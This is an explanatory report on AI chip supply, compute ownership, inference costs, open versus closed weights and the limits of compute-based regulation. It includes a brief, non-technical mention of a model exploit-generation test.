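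Export controls cause only part of the shortage. Beijing could relieve much of it by letting the H200s in, but its officials appear to accept worse service now in exchange for guaranteed customers for Chinese chips. Newer GPUs such as Blackwell are scarce because of the export controls, not Beijing's policy, and servers that use them cost more than 20 million yuan on the mainland.

Other evidence suggests that the controls are speeding up the growth of a separate Chinese industry. Nvidia once held about 95% of China's advanced-chip market, but Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in 2026 that its share of China's accelerator market had fallen to zero. Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. It has moved the release of its next chip, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. DeepSeek's engineers now write software for Ascend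 first, which reduces the advantage Nvidia had from its CUDA programming tools.

Some US officials came to the same conclusion and hoped that controlled H200 sales would slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing's reluctance to accept the chips suggests that it expected the same effect. However, China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and demand for AI chips has grown everywhere, so Huawei's accelerator sales would probably have grown even without the controls. The controls most plausibly helped Huawei in software, because companies that could buy Nvidia's chips freely had little reason to rewrite their code.

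Ascend chips are good enough for inference that Chinese companies can use them in place of Nvidia's wherever Huawei can supply enough. They have not yet replaced Nvidia's chips for training frontier models, and a company that cannot train such models will eventually have only older ones to run. DeepSeek's attempt to train V5 on Ascend will therefore be a better test of the separate industry than Huawei's sales.

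## Who gains control when running models becomes cheaper

When running a model becomes cheaper, people with small budgets can start using it, and companies with large budgets can do more with it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Meanwhile, the companies that spend the most also get more for their money, and they usually reach new capabilities first.

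Their model covers training, where spending buys a better model. In inference the model already exists and spending buys tokens. The two effects still apply, because someone with more tokens to use can run a larger model, run more copies of it or let it reason for longer.

### A budget of $1,000, before and after a tenfold fall in cost

A security patch reveals the flaw it repairs, and users who have not yet received it are still vulnerable. In November 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether a model that anyone can download could turn such patches into attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, in an offline test environment, for about $1,000 each. If better chips cut the cost of the same run to $100, more people could afford such attacks.

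| Budget | Successful attacks at $1,000 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Someone with $100 can now do what used to cost $1,000. But a $1 million budget still buys a thousand times as much as a $1,000 budget, and its owner can also try harder problems. The researchers could not repeat the attack on Google's Chrome browser, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. Those who can pay for a stronger model, or for a hundred times as much reasoning per attempt, will be the first to find out whether it does.

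Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the most compute could use their better models for defence, finding security flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. That would not have helped in the Firefox test, where the developers had already fixed the flaws but users had not yet received the update.

The performance effect is weak for tasks that have a ceiling on accuracy. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve the result. Email sorting is probably near its ceiling already. In a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a small lead can decide the outcome, so the side with more compute may keep winning however cheap the models become.

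Costs also fall by different amounts for different buyers. Pilz and colleagues say that companies with their own chips probably pay less for them and get them earlier. SemiAnalysis estimates that, when speed per user is low, Google gets about two-thirds more work per dollar from an Ironwood TPU than the owner of a B200 gets from that chip. A customer who rents the B200 also pays the cloud company's margin.

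Users are also paying a wider range of prices. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that people no longer all had the same AI product, because OpenAI was adding a tier that cost ten times as much. He expects price differences to grow as models use more inference for each answer.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's. The hyperscalers rent out much of their hardware, so ownership and use differ. The table combines the estimates of use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the ownership notes in its *AI Chip Owners*.

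| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

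The five laboratories used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that were probably in operation. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' work, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their amount each year while the total triples, they will have over 80% in five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the two companies would have to keep paying for that growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

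H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, which rarely limits decode, so Epoch AI built a second measure that also counts memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many agents a chip can serve when each has 262,000 tokens of stored conversation. By this measure one GB300 is worth eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on the work. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for 73% of the world's capacity by the second measure but only 50% of its peak arithmetic. The companies that bought the newest chips therefore have a larger share of inference capacity than the ownership figures suggest. The measure ignores software quality, though, and in a check with Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed.

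Most of this hardware is in the United States, which has received 72% of compute since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China has received about 10%. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an estimate that independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of serving a country's citizens, but a government that wants its own data centres still has to buy the chips from the same few companies.

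### TSMC, three memory makers and the 2026 shortage

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide most of the rest, according to Epoch AI. All three companies depend on TSMC to make their processors and package them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM, according to Epoch AI. A customer who replaces Nvidia's GPUs with TPUs or AMD's GPUs therefore still depends on the same factories. Huawei is the main exception, since SMIC makes its chips and Huawei now designs its own HBM.

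Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $53 billion on producing their chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The hyperscalers' capital spending was almost three times as much in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The hyperscalers could easily pay more for chips, so they are limited by how many the factories can make. *The AI Hardware Primer*, published in the personal newsletter williamdavid, reports that customers have already reserved all of TSMC's advanced packaging through 2027.

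Memory has the same problem, and it also affects people who never buy an accelerator. HBM and ordinary memory come from the same manufacturers and compete for the same silicon wafers. Micron has said its HBM takes about three times as much wafer as the same amount of DDR5. At that ratio, the 288 GB of HBM on one GB300 GPU takes as much wafer as about 860 GB of ordinary memory, enough for nine Mac Studios with 96 GB each. The 2026 shortage therefore raised the price of the hardware that small sites use to run large models.

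The largest buyers protect themselves against shortages by ordering hardware years ahead. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, puts Google's commitments at $811 billion and Apple's at $57 billion. A start-up or a university cannot sign contracts of that size and has to buy what is left. In a shortage, cheaper chips therefore widen access less than their manufacturing cost would suggest.

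Nvidia has lost some of its hold over the five largest cloud companies. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, reports that Nvidia's share of their capital spending fell from 33.2% to 26.8% in three quarters. One likely reason is that these companies use chips of their own, though more expensive memory and buildings would also lower the share. TSMC loses little when Google replaces a GPU with a TPU, because it manufactures both.

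### Contracts between chip makers and developers

In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450-series GPUs, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. For comparison, OpenAI's entire data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the companies will use Claude to improve ROCm, AMD's programming tools.

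An Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 2 gigawatts would cost about $64 billion, so AMD's investment would cover at most 8% of the total. The deal gives AMD a guaranteed customer and help with software, its weakest point, while Anthropic gets another supplier to bargain with. But if demand for Claude falls, AMD's sales and its investment would both suffer. Other buyers may also have to wait longer for AMD's chips.

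Anthropic has made similar arrangements with its competitors. In April it agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, and it planned to buy many TPUs in 2026 as well as rent them. Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, but Google Cloud earns money from Anthropic's growth. Google also sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those chips have more computing power than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

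Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the full $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.70 an hour, more than twice the $2.60 that Yuan and Long's formula gives for an H100. The true rate is lower because the contract covers more hardware, but Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying a large premium.

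A developer that rents chips from a competitor depends on that competitor to renew the contract. Anthropic spreads this risk by renting from several companies and using at least four kinds of chip, which makes more work for its engineers. Few smaller developers could afford to keep their software running well on that many kinds of chip.

### Open weights, rival providers and falling prices

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The gap averaged eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points, so the gap may have widened.

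Anyone with enough memory can run an open-weight model, but one of the largest, Kimi K3, takes up 1.56 TB, so most of its users will reach it through a company that hosts it. They can choose between hosts, because any company with the hardware can offer the same model. TelecomTV's report lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing smaller cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together still have 61% of the whole cloud market, which includes much besides AI.

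Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of model quality has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The price of renting a GPU for an hour, however, rose about 30% in 2026. Answers can get cheaper while GPU time gets more expensive because smaller models and better software reduce the GPU time each answer needs. Customers who are happy with last year's quality therefore pay much less than before, while those who need the best model, or want to train one, pay the higher price for GPU time.

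### What chips allow and what weights allow

Control of the chips and control of the weights give their holders different powers.

| Position | Can do | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Has open weights, rents chips | Run, alter and keep the model, and change provider | Cloud companies' prices and rules |
| Has open weights and inference chips | Run the model without anyone's permission | Developers for newer models, manufacturers for more chips |
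| Has closed weights, rents chips | Set prices, refuse customers, correct or withdraw the model | The owners of the data centres |
| Has closed weights and its own chip design | The same, at lower cost | TSMC and the HBM makers |

Someone who has only inference chips usually cannot train the next model. The standard training method stores about 16 bytes per weight: the weight, its current correction and two running averages of earlier corrections. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.1 TB of memory during training, compared with 35 GB when running at 4 bits per weight.

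Training also needs far more arithmetic. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At their peak rate, which real training runs don't reach on either chip, 100,000 H100s would finish it in 58 days. The same number of H20s would take over a year, although the H20 generates text faster.

Inference chips can still do part of the work of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the successful ones. Writing those attempts is inference, so a company could use cheap inference chips for it and save its better chips for updating the weights.

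A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up the powers in the third row of the table. Pilz and colleagues call this irreversible proliferation. A developer that keeps its weights closed can refuse a dangerous request or correct a flaw for everyone at once, unless it has sold the model wired into a chip, as Taalas's design would allow. Stolen weights give the thief the same control over the model as published weights would, and they become more useful as inference gets cheaper.

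### What training thresholds miss

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then test the model and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* explains that a model trained with less compute than the threshold can later gain advanced capabilities if its operator lets it use much more computation for each answer.

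Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in this kind of inference would derail governance by training thresholds. DeepSeek-R1, for example, does about 74 billion operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning take 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025 would have needed about ten months to reach that threshold.

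Regulators could not fix this by applying the same kind of threshold to inference. No single task would use enough operations to come near it, and a threshold on a model's total operations would catch the most popular models, whether or not they were dangerous.

The European law also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or its number of users. Evaluators can give a model a large reasoning budget when they test it, though they have to guess how much its users will be able to afford in a year or two. Ord treats inference that a laboratory runs as part of a larger training programme as a separate case with different effects. The European law partly covers that case because, under its recitals, the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data counts towards the threshold.

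Ord also argued that growth in inference would make open weights less important, since people would need a lot of hardware to get the best results from them. In his revised report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he says only that it would "somewhat lower" their importance. The $1,000 Firefox attacks are a reason to be even more cautious about this claim, and cheaper chips weaken the protection that comes from needing so much hardware. If a dangerous result needs $100,000 of reasoning, a tenfold fall in cost makes it affordable for someone with $10,000.

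*The Inference Gap*, which Caparelli Piochi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), points out that agents make the problem harder to measure. An agent calls a model many times for one task, so its total computation can be large even if each call is small. The operator may also divide the calls among several developers' models, and then no one developer knows the total.

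### Counting chips and checking customers

Regulators can find large inference sites more easily than they can judge what happens inside them. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, and five American companies own most of the chips. Outsiders can estimate the size of some sites even in China. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Pilz and colleagues proposed in 2023 that governments monitor large deployments and step in quickly when a model causes harm. They expected this to reduce the most severe risks until smaller users could run equally capable models.

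National totals are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates from April 2026, one based on chip supplies and the other on the computing needs of Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk's analysts consider the number reliable only to within a factor of ten. Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling and chips rented abroad. The analysts want the US government to require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must.

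A US rule of November 2026 partly restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule treats any foreign data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. The government expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the best models. It doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

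A threshold for each data centre limits training more effectively than inference, because spreading one training run over distant sites slows it down. Requests from different users are independent, so a company could serve them from ten sites with 700 H100s each, all below the limit of about 760. The rule also counts only arithmetic, so it underrates chips like the H20 that are good at inference.

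Customer checks show who rents the chips, but the provider would have to read the prompts to learn what the customer does with them. Many businesses would object to this, and confidentiality is already a common reason for buying their own machines, which these checks don't cover. The checks would also miss small users. At Yuan and Long's hourly rate, $1,000 rents a server with eight H100s for two days. Those eight chips are about 1% of the number that the American rule allows without a licence.
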